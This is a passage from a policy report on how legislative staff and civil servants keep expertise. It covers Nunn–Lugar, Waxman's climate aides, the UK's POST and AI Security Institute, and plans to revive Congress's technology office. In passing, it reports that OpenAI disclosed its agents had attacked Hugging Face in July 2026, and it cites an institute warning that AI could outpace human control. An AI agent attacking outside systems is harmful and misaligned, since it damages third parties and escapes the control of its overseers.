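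Foundations had paid for this kind of research for years. Carnegie began a programme on avoiding nuclear war in 1983, and in 1989 the MacArthur Foundation gave the Brookings Institution $5 million over five years. Carter and Perry had often met both senators at Carnegie's events. A researcher with foundation money sat down with Senate aides and wrote a bill, which is close to what critics of the Horizon fellowship object to, though the senators knew who was paying because Hamburg had arranged the meeting.

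Soviet officials may deserve as much credit for the vote as the researchers do. *So Little Time, So Many Weapons, So Much to Do*, an article from the time, notes that the vote followed a lobbying visit by the people who ran the Soviet weapons complex. Senators who had just heard them ask for help probably needed less persuading from a Harvard study.

Draft text mattered least here of the things a legislature can carry over. The oldest wording was about three months old, while the aides' knowledge and the senators' contacts went back years.

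### Who kept Nunn–Lugar going

The programme needed new money and authority from Congress long after the shock of 1991 had faded. Nunn lost his chairmanship when Republicans won the Senate in 1994, and he retired in January 1997. By then, several people who had helped create the programme were running it from the executive branch. Perry was secretary of defence from 1994 to 1997, Carter was the assistant secretary responsible for the programme, and Bell handled arms control at the White House from 1993 to 1999.

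Lugar stayed in the Senate until January 2013, and some of his aides stayed nearly as long. Marty Morris was his chief of staff for 23 years, according to biographies published by the National Security Archive (2021). Kenneth Myers III, a different person from the Ken Myers of 1991, joined Lugar's staff in 1995 and moved to the Foreign Relations Committee in 2003, where he also covered the programme. He left the Senate in 2009 and became director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which runs the programme.

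The senators also kept recruiting colleagues. In June 1996, a few months before Nunn retired, he and Lugar proposed another amendment on the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Its cosponsors included Pete Domenici, Joe Biden, Phil Gramm and Orrin Hatch (Congressional Record, 1996). In 2005 Lugar took a new senator, Barack Obama, to see former Soviet weapons sites.

After leaving the Senate, Nunn founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative with the media owner Ted Turner in 2001, which gave the subject a standing organization outside government. Its first president, Charles Curtis, had been deputy secretary of energy. An idea that began with senators and researchers now had support in Congress, the Pentagon and a nonprofit, so it could survive the loss of any one of them.

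None of this guaranteed results. An early critique, the Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act*, complained that the programme had achieved little and turned into a Pentagon bureaucracy. Soskis's count for 2009, 7,514 nuclear warheads and 768 intercontinental missiles dismantled or eliminated, makes that criticism look premature. Lugar recalled in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Ask an Expert* (2016) that work with Russia ended around June 2013. He had left the Senate a few months earlier, but Moscow's decisions contributed much more to the ending than his departure did.

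### The Observer Group after the Cold War

The group in which Nunn and Lugar had learned about arms control also lasted, but it lost much of its value. In its early years, the leaders of both parties and President Ronald Reagan supported it. Every original member voted for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the Senate approved 93 to 5 in 1988.

In 1999 Trent Lott, the Republican leader, widened the remit of the Senate Arms Control Observer Group to include missile defence and export controls, and renamed it the National Security Working Group. The Senate also rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty that year, although Lugar and many experienced aides were still there. The group then did little for almost a decade because President George W. Bush pursued few binding treaties.

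The group revived in 2009, when the Obama administration was negotiating New START, another treaty with Russia. About half the invited senators attended its meetings. But Jon Kyl, the main Republican negotiator, used them to find weaknesses in the treaty and attack it in front of his colleagues. The Senate approved New START with 13 Republican votes, only four of them from members of the group.

Kyl came prepared and asked hard questions. He knew the subject but wanted a different result, so the problem was not a lack of expertise. The same could happen to the AI caucuses if one party comes to see AI safety as the other party's cause.

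### Henry Waxman's aides and the climate bill of 2009

Henry Waxman, a Democrat from Los Angeles, sat in the House from 1975 to 2015 and was one of the main authors of the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. In 1992 he introduced a bill that *Energy & Environment*, a page from his office, calls the first in Congress to stabilise the climate. The House did not pass a bill limiting greenhouse gases across the economy until 2009, and Republicans controlled the chamber for 12 of the years in between.

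Philip Barnett worked for Waxman on both the 1990 amendments and the 2009 bill, the second time as staff director of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Co-Equal's *Phil Barnett* credits him with a part in the 1990 amendments and 25 years on Capitol Hill. Pay records would make him look like a short-term employee, because he often changed positions. He did so four times in eight years, working for both the majority and the minority, according to *Capitol Hill*, his note for Harvard law students (Barnett 2022).

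Greg Dotson joined Waxman in 1996 and was chief counsel of the energy and environment subcommittee by 2009. Roll Call's *Energy* (2009) profiled him and nine other aides that May. He said that for years he could meet anyone who asked, but that he had much less time once Waxman chaired the full committee. His colleague Lorie Schmidt, who was drafting the bill, said the same. Both had to rely on the knowledge and contacts they had gained before the subject became urgent.

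Waxman had taken the chair a few months earlier from another Democrat, John Dingell, who had approached climate change differently. According to Hill Heat, a website on climate politics, Waxman introduced a bill in March 2007 to cut emissions by 80% by 2050, while Dingell, a longtime defender of the car industry, used hearings and policy papers to develop his own draft. Schmidt had joined the committee under Dingell after 15 years at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and Waxman kept her.

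Waxman and Ed Markey introduced their bill, H.R. 2454, on 15 May 2009. It would have capped emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Reilly and Bogardus (2016) recount in *7 years later, failed Waxman-Markey bill still makes waves* that the House passed it by 219 votes to 212 on 26 June. Barnett told them that the staff had worked on the bill seven days a week for six months.

Staff experience only partly explains that vote. The Los Angeles Times' *Compromise shaped climate bill* puts more weight on the Democrats' willingness to make deals with interest groups. Long-serving aides probably knew which concessions would win votes and which would ruin the bill, but it would have failed with the same staff if four members had switched sides.

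### Experienced Senate aides and no vote

The Senate's staff were just as well prepared. Bob Simon had worked for the chairman of its energy committee, Jeff Bingaman, for 15 years. Chris Miller, who advised Majority Leader Harry Reid, had spent half of his 46 years on natural resource issues in Congress. Karen Billups, the energy committee's Republican chief counsel, had about 20 years of experience with energy issues and told Roll Call that colleagues tested ideas on her because of her "institutional memory".

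Reid never brought the climate bill to a vote. Health care took up the Senate's time. Senator Ted Kennedy died in August 2009, and Scott Brown, a Republican, won his seat in January 2010. That left Democrats one vote short of the 60 they needed to end debate, a shortfall that staff expertise could not make up.

Dotson told Reilly and Bogardus that the Democrats had wrongly assumed business support would bring Republican votes. They won over many companies, but few Republicans followed. Supporters of an AI bill might make the same assumption today because OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois law, and an aide who was there in 2009 could warn them.

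The people behind the bill then went on to different jobs. By 2016 Barnett was a consultant, Dotson was at the Center for American Progress, a think tank, and Waxman had joined his son's lobbying firm. Markey called the Obama administration's rules for power plants "based largely" on the bill. As a sponsor, he has reason to think so, but there was at least some continuity of staff. Michael Goo helped draft the bill and later worked on EPA's greenhouse gas rules, according to Waxman Strategies' *Michael Goo*.

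### The aides who came back

In 2019, after Democrats won back the House, its new climate committee brought back two staff members who had worked on the Waxman-Markey climate bill, Ana Unruh Cohen for Markey and Alison Cassady for Waxman (Johnson 2019, Hill Heat). Unruh Cohen had been deputy director of the previous House climate committee, so the new one started with somebody who knew how the old one had worked.

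Dotson's return mattered more. He took leave from teaching law at the University of Oregon in 2021 to become chief counsel of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, according to *Greg Dotson is Down to Earth on Climate Legislation* (Dorsch, 2023). He held the post while Congress developed and passed the Inflation Reduction Act (H.R. 5376), which became law on 16 August 2022.

The act left out the emissions cap, the main idea of the 2009 bill, but it amended the Clean Air Act to label six greenhouse gases as air pollutants. Roll Call's *Reconciliation language shores up EPA clean air authority* (2022) explains that this may strengthen a 2007 Supreme Court ruling that let EPA regulate them. Tom Carper, who chaired the committee, called the changes "the most significant" since 1990. Dotson had spent much of his career working for an author of the 1990 law.

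Carper praised Dotson's decades of service in the Congressional Record's *Tribute to Greg Dotson* (2022). A retirement tribute does not show who wrote which clause, but Dotson's career shows that a staffer can spend years outside Congress and return with expertise that is still useful. Democrats also used a budget procedure that required only a simple majority in the Senate, so they no longer needed the larger majority they had failed to get in 2010.

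The same law also has technology-neutral tax credits, which reward clean electricity whatever its source. Senator Ron Wyden had proposed them in the Clean Energy for America Act, which he introduced in 2019 (S. 1288) and again in 2021 (S. 1298). The two bills are good evidence that his office kept the proposal, but they don't name the aides who did the work, so this case is weaker evidence about long service than Dotson's.

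### The cases that nobody writes up

Bell, Combs and Myers appear in memoirs because their bill passed. An aide who spent 15 years preparing for a crisis that never came is unlikely to appear in one. Roll Call also chose its ten aides because they were working on the biggest energy bill of the year, so its list doesn't show how many equally experienced people were working on forgotten bills.

Waxman was not a typical member either. A record of his achievements hosted by KFF (2014) quotes a profile describing campaigns "beyond the patience of most lawmakers". He told Reilly and Bogardus that a tobacco law had taken him 15 years.

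The 2009 climate bill is less subject to this bias, because both chambers had experienced aides but only the House passed it. This evidence suggests that long-serving staff help members use opportunities but rarely create them.

### Why they could stay, and what AI aides have

The long careers of arms control and climate staff are only roughly comparable to work on AI in late 2026, since few people in Congress worked on AI before 2017 and nobody there could have 20 years' experience of frontier models.

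| Condition | Nunn–Lugar | Waxman's climate work | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member who keeps winning | Nunn served 24 years, Lugar 36 | Waxman served 40 years | Cantwell, Young and Heinrich are staying, but several House sponsors are newer |
| A senior committee post | Nunn chaired Armed Services | Waxman chaired Energy and Commerce | Cantwell is in line to chair Commerce; Obernolte's party is losing the House |
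| A bill that keeps coming back | The annual defence bill | Clean air, energy and drinking water laws | The defence bill, where AI competes with everything else |
| Researchers outside Congress | Harvard, Stanford and Brookings | Environmental groups and think tanks | Think tanks and nonprofits, many with the same few donors |

A member's seat has to be safe in primaries as well as general elections. Lugar lost his in a 2012 primary, after 36 years. A senior committee post lets a member move trusted aides onto the committee's payroll, as Lugar did with Myers.

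Besides doing research, the outside organisations employed people between jobs in Congress. Joseph Goffman worked for the Senate environment committee on the 1990 amendments, which created the country's first system for trading pollution permits, and later held posts at EPA and the Environmental Defense Fund. He returned to the Senate in 2005 and to the committee in 2008, according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2008). Three of Roll Call's ten aides had also left Congress and come back. Billups came back with industry experience, having spent four years lobbying for a power company.

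Former aides could wait at one of many AI organisations for a chance to return to Congress, but AI companies would pay them much more. Whether they return may matter more than how long their first stint lasts. A member who wants them back will need committee jobs to offer, which the new Democratic chairs will have in January 2027.

Technical knowledge probably goes out of date faster in AI than it did in arms control or climate. A Soviet warhead in 1991 was much like one from 1981, and in 2022 Dotson could still use what he knew about the Clean Air Act because it was still the main law. An AI aide who came back after ten years would have to relearn the technology, though not how to negotiate with a hostile committee. Governments also controlled the nuclear weapons and could brief senators on them in secret, whereas companies hold most of the evidence about frontier AI.

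The politics also differ. Nunn–Lugar spent public money on securing and dismantling another country's weapons and put few burdens on American companies. A frontier AI law would regulate some of the richest companies in the country, so the climate bill is a closer but less encouraging comparison.

The easiest gap for Congress to close is the lack of a recurring AI bill. Aides had reason to keep up with Soviet weapons because Congress took up a defence bill every year. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for only three years. Short authorisations are difficult for the agency, but somebody in Congress would have to review its work again before the money ran out, even if AI was no longer in the news.

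## The United Kingdom: parliamentary science advice and civil service rotation

Any member of Congress can draft a serious bill, but in the UK most bills that become law come from ministers. Civil servants work out the policy and government lawyers write the text. The governing party usually has a majority in the House of Commons and controls most of its timetable, so a bill rarely passes without a minister's support. Parliament mainly examines and amends what ministers propose, and it has few staff to do this. Most of the expertise needed to write an AI law therefore has to be in government departments, where officials change jobs often.

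### Parliament's permanent advisers

The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) has advised both Houses for more than 35 years. It publishes peer-reviewed briefings, answers confidential enquiries and finds experts, mainly for select committees, the cross-party groups that examine a department or a subject. It has 13 permanent staff, according to *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* (2026), less than a tenth as many as the science team at the US Government Accountability Office.

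POST makes up some of the difference with temporary researchers. PhD students usually come for three months and help write a briefing or support a committee inquiry. In Blopig's *Not-Proteins in Parliament*, a researcher who normally works on proteins describes a placement spent reviewing the evidence on AI and employment. More senior academics, called Thematic Research Leads, work in POST part-time for two years. UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Thematic Research Leads* invites applications for seven such posts from April 2027 to March 2029, one of them covering AI, digital and technology.

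Parliament probably retains more knowledge from these placements than a congressional office does from a fellow. A POST fellow works under a permanent adviser, and the fellow's briefing goes into a public archive that starts in 1989. But neither fellows nor advisers write bills, so the archive contains little that a minister could introduce as legislation.

POST was working on AI well before ChatGPT. Its board approved a briefing on AI and healthcare in 2020 (Bournemouth University, 2020). Members can get an introduction to the more extreme risks from the House of Commons Library, whose specialists do much the same job as the Congressional Research Service. The Library's *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) covers possible harms, disagreements about how likely they are, and how governments are responding. It was published on 12 October 2026, a day before a Commons committee questioned former employees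 of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Parliament employs the clerks and specialists who staff each select committee. They work for the whole committee rather than for one party, and they keep their jobs after an election. In Congress, by contrast, a party can lose up to half of its committee staff when the majority changes.

Members with a shared interest can also form an all-party parliamentary group, which resembles a congressional caucus and has no formal powers. Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative MP, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, set up the group on AI in 2017. Metcalfe lost his seat in 2024, but Clement-Jones has a seat for life, and in September 2026 he was trying to amend a government bill so that ministers could shut down a dangerous AI model.

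### A Commons inquiry across the 2024 election

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into AI governance in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. It published an interim report in August 2023 and a final one on 28 May 2024, two days before Parliament was dissolved for a general election. The members were concerned that the government's new AI Safety Institute had been unable to test some companies' models before release, and they wanted the next government to name any developer that refused access.

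Greg Clark, the committee's Conservative chair, did not stand again. Labour won the election, and the Labour MP Chi Onwurah became chair. The committee soon took up AI again, but in an inquiry into social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms, where testing frontier models was no longer the main subject.

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the committee had scrutinised. Commons committees mostly follow the structure of government, so much of the work passed to the committee that examines the enlarged business department. Onwurah is not among the 11 members listed in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

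That report identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. The second is that nobody has a legal power to demand access to a model, a problem Clark's committee had raised two and a half years earlier. The new members may have learned this from the earlier report, but they could just as easily have heard it from the institute's staff, who gave evidence in October. An expert body that stays in place can teach each new committee the same lesson, though this takes up some of the committee's time.

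The members learned quickly. They held their first hearing on 13 October and agreed the report four weeks later, on 10 November. They wanted access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, mandatory incident reporting, a power to halt deployment and better protection for whistleblowers.

Committees with peers on them are more stable. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported on large language models in February 2024. ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’* describes its warning that a few technology firms could take control of the market. The committee's report also covered copyright, a subject it returned to in March 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026). The committee clearly stayed interested in AI after the election,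 but its members had never been very worried about catastrophe.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has up to six members from each House, spent more than a year on an AI inquiry. The transcript of its *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) lists ten members at a hearing in October 2025. Eight of them were still on the committee when it reported the following September. The chair passed from Lord Alton, a crossbench peer, to the Labour MP Alex Sobel, but both had attended that hearing and Alton stayed on as a member.

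### Why civil servants keep moving

Civil servants are politically neutral and keep their posts when an election changes the party in power, but they leave for other reasons. *Moving on*, a 2019 study by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, found that several departments, including the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, lost a quarter of their staff each year, and that managers stayed in one post for less than two years.

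The FDA, a union for senior officials, reported that the think tank put the direct cost at up to £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity, a small sum for an organisation with hundreds of thousands of employees. The researchers thought the indirect costs were higher. They found that changes of leadership had contributed to the troubles of Universal Credit, a large welfare reform, and that weak institutional memory had damaged policymaking in several areas.

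In 2023–24, 7.5% of officials left government, down from about 8.9% the year before, according to Civil Service World's *Proportion of officials leaving the civil service falls*. But moves between departments reached a record high that year. Together, departures and transfers came to just under 13% of staff, The Independent reported. This total seems to leave out officials who change subject within a department, such as from AI to broadband policy.

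Pay explains much of the movement. An official who gets better at the same job usually receives little more than the annual pay award, which governments held down for years. A promotion pays more, but officials normally have to apply for an advertised vacancy, and there may not be one in their subject. Someone who has spent three years learning how AI companies test models may therefore have a good financial reason to take a job in rail policy. The Institute for Government found that pay structures "incentivise such movement", and that inflation increased the movement by eroding salaries. This erosion also contributed to grade inflation, in which departments give people a higher grade than their work requires to pay them more.

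In January 2026 the Institute for Government described a government plan to combine savings targets with schemes that pay staff to leave the civil service. The think tank broadly supported the targets. However, officials with technical skills may be among the first to accept these payments, since they can most easily find work elsewhere.

### The AI Security Institute as an exception

The government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit, to test frontier models and research their risks. Its staff soon grew to around 250, according to an advertisement for a *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*. They included experienced civil servants and researchers who would normally work for AI companies.

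Ordinary government pay would not have attracted many of those researchers. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* reproduces an AISI advertisement that offers a base salary of £68,770 at each of the top two levels. The institute adds a "technical talent allowance", which brings the total to between £125,000 and £135,000 at level 6 and to £145,000 at level 7, where the allowance is more than half of the pay.

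The allowance reverses the usual incentive. Researchers can earn more by getting better at research, and would presumably lose the allowance if they moved to an ordinary post in another department. It does less to stop people leaving for AI companies, which can pay far more.

The institute also needed an exception to the hiring rules. The Civil Service Commission, which makes sure the government recruits through fair and open competition, describes the arrangement in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). AISI approached the Commission in 2024 because the people it wanted were among the most heavily recruited in their fields and had their own expectations about how employers hire. The Commission agreed to a pilot with safeguards, such as publishing the exceptions it approved for senior posts, and has since offered the same approach to other organisations.

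There seems to be no published figure for AISI's annual staff turnover. The institute clearly worries about turnover, because it has advertised a £44,620 job managing pay, reward and retention. By June 2026 it was also recruiting for two of its most senior posts, *Director AISI* and *Chief Research Officer*. The institute could have lost a lot of knowledge at once through these two vacancies, though they do not prove that many researchers were leaving.

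The organisation itself has survived political change. A Conservative government founded it, and Labour kept it after taking office in July 2024. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) and gave more weight to crime and national security, and less to subjects such as bias. It continued after its parent department ceased to exist. AISI was still hiring in August 2026, and the 2026 Budget gave it a further £120 million, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of its American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's.

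### Three years of expertise and no frontier AI law

Britain's expertise on AI has not been enough to produce an AI law, which California already has. Labour promised one in its 2024 manifesto, with binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. Ministers then delayed the consultation. In evidence on the UK Parliament website, a witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". There was still no bill by September 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

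The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill on 14 September. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, it said that British law mostly applies when somebody uses an AI system, leaving responsibility with users rather than developers. Regulators can neither test a system before release nor stop the release. The committee wanted stricter duties for riskier systems and a single AI regulator with the power to enforce them. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, it also recommended bans on some kinds of AI after a public consultation, including a ban on developing very powerful systems such as artificial superintelligence. The government's reply was due by 14 November.

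Other people had been keeping proposals alive in the meantime, several of them in the House of Lords.

| Proposal | Who promoted it | Latest position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bill on the most powerful models | Labour, since its 2024 manifesto | Never introduced |
| AI Regulation Bill | Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, since 2023 | Still campaigning in February; secured a Lords debate in June |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Alex Sobel | Introduced in September; little chance of passing |
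| Emergency shutdown power | Lord Clement-Jones | Government rejected it in September |
| Power to inspect and test AI companies | Government | Added to its proposals for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October |
| AI Safety and Security Bill | Commons business committee | Recommended in November for the next session |

Holmes is the clearest British example of a policy entrepreneur. His bill fell when Parliament dissolved in 2024, and he reintroduced it the following year. The leaflet he gave other members in February 2026, *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, still directed them to the 2023 text. A seat for life lets a peer wait for a policy window much longer than most members of Congress can, but it doesn't bring government support. Experienced colleagues don't always agree, either. In the June debate, Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, defended the previous government's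 approach and opposed a single AI regulator, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

UnHerd (2026) reported that the campaign group ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill. The same group backed the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress, so an organisation again carried ideas between legislatures. But bills from individual MPs rarely pass without the government's help, so an outside group that wants a British law has to persuade a minister.

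AISI can make it easier for ministers not to legislate. When the government rejected Clement-Jones's shutdown power, its spokesperson promised a "long-term, science-led approach" and gave the institute's work as an example. The spokesperson also raised the serious objection that blocking a model in Britain would not stop anyone developing or misusing it elsewhere.

About a month later, ministers took a partial step in the same direction. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a new clause that would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. AISI had been testing models by agreement for almost three years, so officials had practical experience to draw on when they wrote the clause, but whether they used it is not public. The clause also followed a summer of incidents and months of pressure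 from both Houses, either of which could explain it even if AISI's experience had no influence.

The strongest evidence of AISI's influence is a letter it sent Burnham in late November. The institute told him it believed, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Existing safety techniques had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. On 30 November Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

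This was a sharp change for a prime minister who had taken office with other priorities. But a cyberattack had just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. It is hard to tell how much the letter would have achieved without the attack. Khan (2026) pointed out the next day, in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, that Burnham still had not promised a new law.

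AISI can inform ministers but cannot propose legislation to Parliament. In California, which had no comparable institute, Scott Wiener could introduce his own bill and try again after a veto. AISI also depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models, which may make its leaders cautious about asking for powers over those companies. The business committee proposed leaving the science to AISI and creating a separate regulator to enforce the rules, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

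### Which system loses less when people move?

The turnover figures allow a rough comparison over three years, again assuming that people leave at a constant rate.

| | Still in the same job | Still in the same institution |
|---|---|---|
| UK civil service | At most about 35% of managers | About 79% of all officials |
| US Congress | 18% of House legislative assistants; 37% of Senate legislative directors | About 56% of aides to re-elected members |

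British officials leave their jobs about as quickly as senior congressional aides do, but many more of them stay in government. The difference in retention is probably smaller than it looks, because the 79% includes prison officers and jobcentre staff as well as policy advisers. At the turnover rate *Moving on* gave for the Treasury, about 42% of staff would remain in the department after three years, though some of those who left would still work elsewhere in government.

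A British official who has moved to another post can also be more useful to a successor than a former congressional aide, because the official and the successor still have the same employer and neither works for a rival party. The British system therefore probably loses less expertise when one person leaves. Parliament's clerks and librarians add to this advantage because they also stay through elections.

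The weakness of the British system is that so much depends on a few people at the top, whereas no congressional leader could reorganise every office working on AI within a week. Koopman (2026) reported in *'Phenomenal waste of time'* that by 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Burnham was facing criticism for abolishing the technology department. James Ball (2026) describes in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* how the prime minister scattered its responsibilities across government. In September, ministers admitted that parts of the old department still had nowhere to go, according to *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*.

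The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, provided some continuity. He had held a junior post in the old department since September 2025, and Burnham brought him into the cabinet. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that Burnham later said he "had to be persuaded" to do this, and credited Narayan with raising everyone's understanding of AI. A Politico journalist quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* wondered whether Narayan was the only person in government who understood the subject. This is unfair to AISI's researchers, but they cannot argue for a bill in cabinet. Prime ministers also move their ministers often, so Narayan may not stay in the post.

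## Proposals to rebuild technical capacity in Congress

Congress once had its own science advice office, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), with more than ten times as many staff as its British counterpart. Most plans for giving Congress more technical expertise would either revive the OTA or borrow from it.

### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 and gave it a board of six senators and six House members, half from each party. According to *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025), the office employed nearly 150 scientists at its peak, and ten outside experts advised the board. Committee leaders requested studies, and the board decided whether to approve them. Staff then reviewed the evidence with a panel of outside experts from different backgrounds. The full report, usually 100 to 300 pages, went to the committee,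 and other members could get a summary. According to Transformer, the OTA produced about 750 reports in 23 years, and its final annual budget was $22 million, or about $45 million in today's money.

The New Republic's *It’s Time to Bring Back Congress’s Nerd Squad* describes a typical case from 1980, when Congress was considering a bill to make manufacturers put chemical markers, called taggants, in explosives so that police could trace a bomb. Manufacturers said the markers were expensive and wouldn't work. The OTA found that the markers could help the police but that there were real concerns about their safety and cost, and it set out the options without choosing one. Congress sided with the manufacturers, but it had the OTA's analysis to consider as well as their claims.

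Republicans under Speaker Newt Gingrich cut funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to zero in 1995 as part of a drive to shrink government. Granger Morgan, a former OTA staff member, told Duffany that its prominent work on subjects such as missile defence had helped make it a target.

Four tests apply to the OTA and to every proposal below: whether the knowledge outlasts the person who acquired it, whether it survives a change of majority, whether staff can answer within days, and whether they can help draft a bill. The OTA's knowledge outlasted the office itself. In November 2001, after letters containing anthrax killed several people, members at a hearing cited an OTA report from 1993. The office survived two changes of party control in the Senate in the 1980s, but not the Republican takeover of both chambers in 1995. It sometimes gave quick answers, though its main product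 was slow to produce. It didn't write bills, but according to the Brennan Center, its staff modelled the effects of different provisions for the committees during the debates over the Clean Air Act.

### Reviving the office

Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so a new Congress would only have to amend it and provide money. Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to do the first of these on 29 October 2026. His cosponsors are the Democrats Sean Casten, Bill Foster and Don Beyer and the Republican Jay Obernolte. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* describes a renamed Congressional Office of Technology with two kinds of work:

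- The board would still approve major assessments, and would try to balance the number requested by each party. The director would report every year on how many requests from each party the office had completed.
- Any member or committee could ask for technical help without the board's approval, including analysis of proposed legislation. The office would have to reply within 14 days.

Takano has pursued this proposal through four Congresses. AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* lists several of the same ideas in his 2019 version, including faster work, requests from any member and temporary posts for outside experts. That bill had 50 Democratic cosponsors and one Republican, Elise Stefanik. The 2023 version had only 11 sponsors, all Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023). Obernolte's support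 is therefore a gain, but the Senate version has lost its Republican, Thom Tillis, who led it in 2019 and 2023. His staff said he did not intend to sponsor it again in the current Congress.

Funding is a bigger problem. The new bill does not specify an amount, and FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* gives $6 million as the most recent request. House appropriators included that sum in their draft for 2020, but the Senate removed it. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million again. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that a modern equivalent of the OTA would cost closer to $100 million a year.

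These figures imply very different offices. At the Government Accountability Office's average staff cost of about $215,000, $6 million would pay for 28 people, with nothing left for outside experts. They could set up an office and produce a few reports, but would struggle to also answer more than 500 members within two weeks. They would probably give shallow answers or miss deadlines, and critics could use either to argue for closing the office again.

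If the bill does not pass by January, Takano can file it again in the next Congress, when his party will control both chambers.

### Giving GAO's technology team a legal basis

GAO's technology team exists because the head of the agency chose to create it, so a later head could close it. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, would write the team into law for ten years. The commission, which Congress set up, published the draft in July 2026 for members of Congress to adopt. Its fact sheet still lists the bill as available for introduction in both chambers.

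The draft would give the team's staff "complete research independence" and a separate entry in GAO's budget request. At the start of each Congress, staff would write to every member about the subjects they could analyse. They could also write short memos explaining a pending bill's purpose, listing similar proposals and recording what Congress had done with them. These memos are the most useful idea in any of the plans for keeping institutional memory. A new aide could have learned from such a memo about the incident-tracking provision missing from the Future of AI Innovation Act.

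The commission proposes $13.4 million a year. Its fact sheet says the bill would "appropriate" this money, but the bill's text only authorises it, so Congress would have to provide it in a later spending law. The text doesn't say whether the money would add to what GAO already spends. If it replaced current spending, it would cover little more than a third of the team.

A legal basis does not guarantee funding, since the OTA had one and still lost all its money. GAO's own budget is a more urgent concern. Roll Call reported that the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28, along party lines, to cut GAO's budget by 25%, to $611.9 million for 2027. The committee's Democrats said in *Legislative Branch* that this would eliminate more than 1,000 jobs. On 12 November 2026, nine days after the election, Senate Republicans published a draft that would give GAO $860 million, the amount it had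 requested. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December, and Heller (2026), in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*, expects appropriators to leave some bills for the next Congress.

### A science adviser for Congress

The same commission drafted a second bill, which would create a small office led by a Congressional Science and Technology Advisor. Under the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), two congressional committees would recommend six candidates for advisor, three from the Congressional Research Service and three from GAO's team. The Speaker and the Senate's president pro tempore would choose one for a renewable five-year term, and the deputy would have to come from the other agency. The office would brief members every month, help committees recruit specialists, lend them its own staff and keep a database of science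 fellows. The draft includes no cost figure, and the bill has no sponsor yet.

The adviser's five-year term would span at least two elections, but either chamber could dismiss the adviser by its own resolution. A new majority in one chamber could therefore remove someone it saw as the other party's choice. The draft also lets the office use unpaid volunteers and invites technology industry leaders to contribute to the briefings. Both provisions would save money but bring back the dependence on outside interests that a public office is supposed to reduce.

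The draft still needs editing. It requires congressional leaders to carry out "paragraph (2)" within 90 days of enactment, but that paragraph is about removing the adviser, and the appointment is in paragraph (1).

### A hub for outside experts

The Brennan Center's November 2023 plan, by Kornberg and Kinsella, would add a science and technology hub to GAO's team. The hub's staff would maintain a collection of research for Congress and run councils of experts with differing views, who would advise throughout a debate. Staff would check the experts for conflicts of interest. The plan also calls for a bipartisan commission on how Congress uses evidence, and for more specialised staff.

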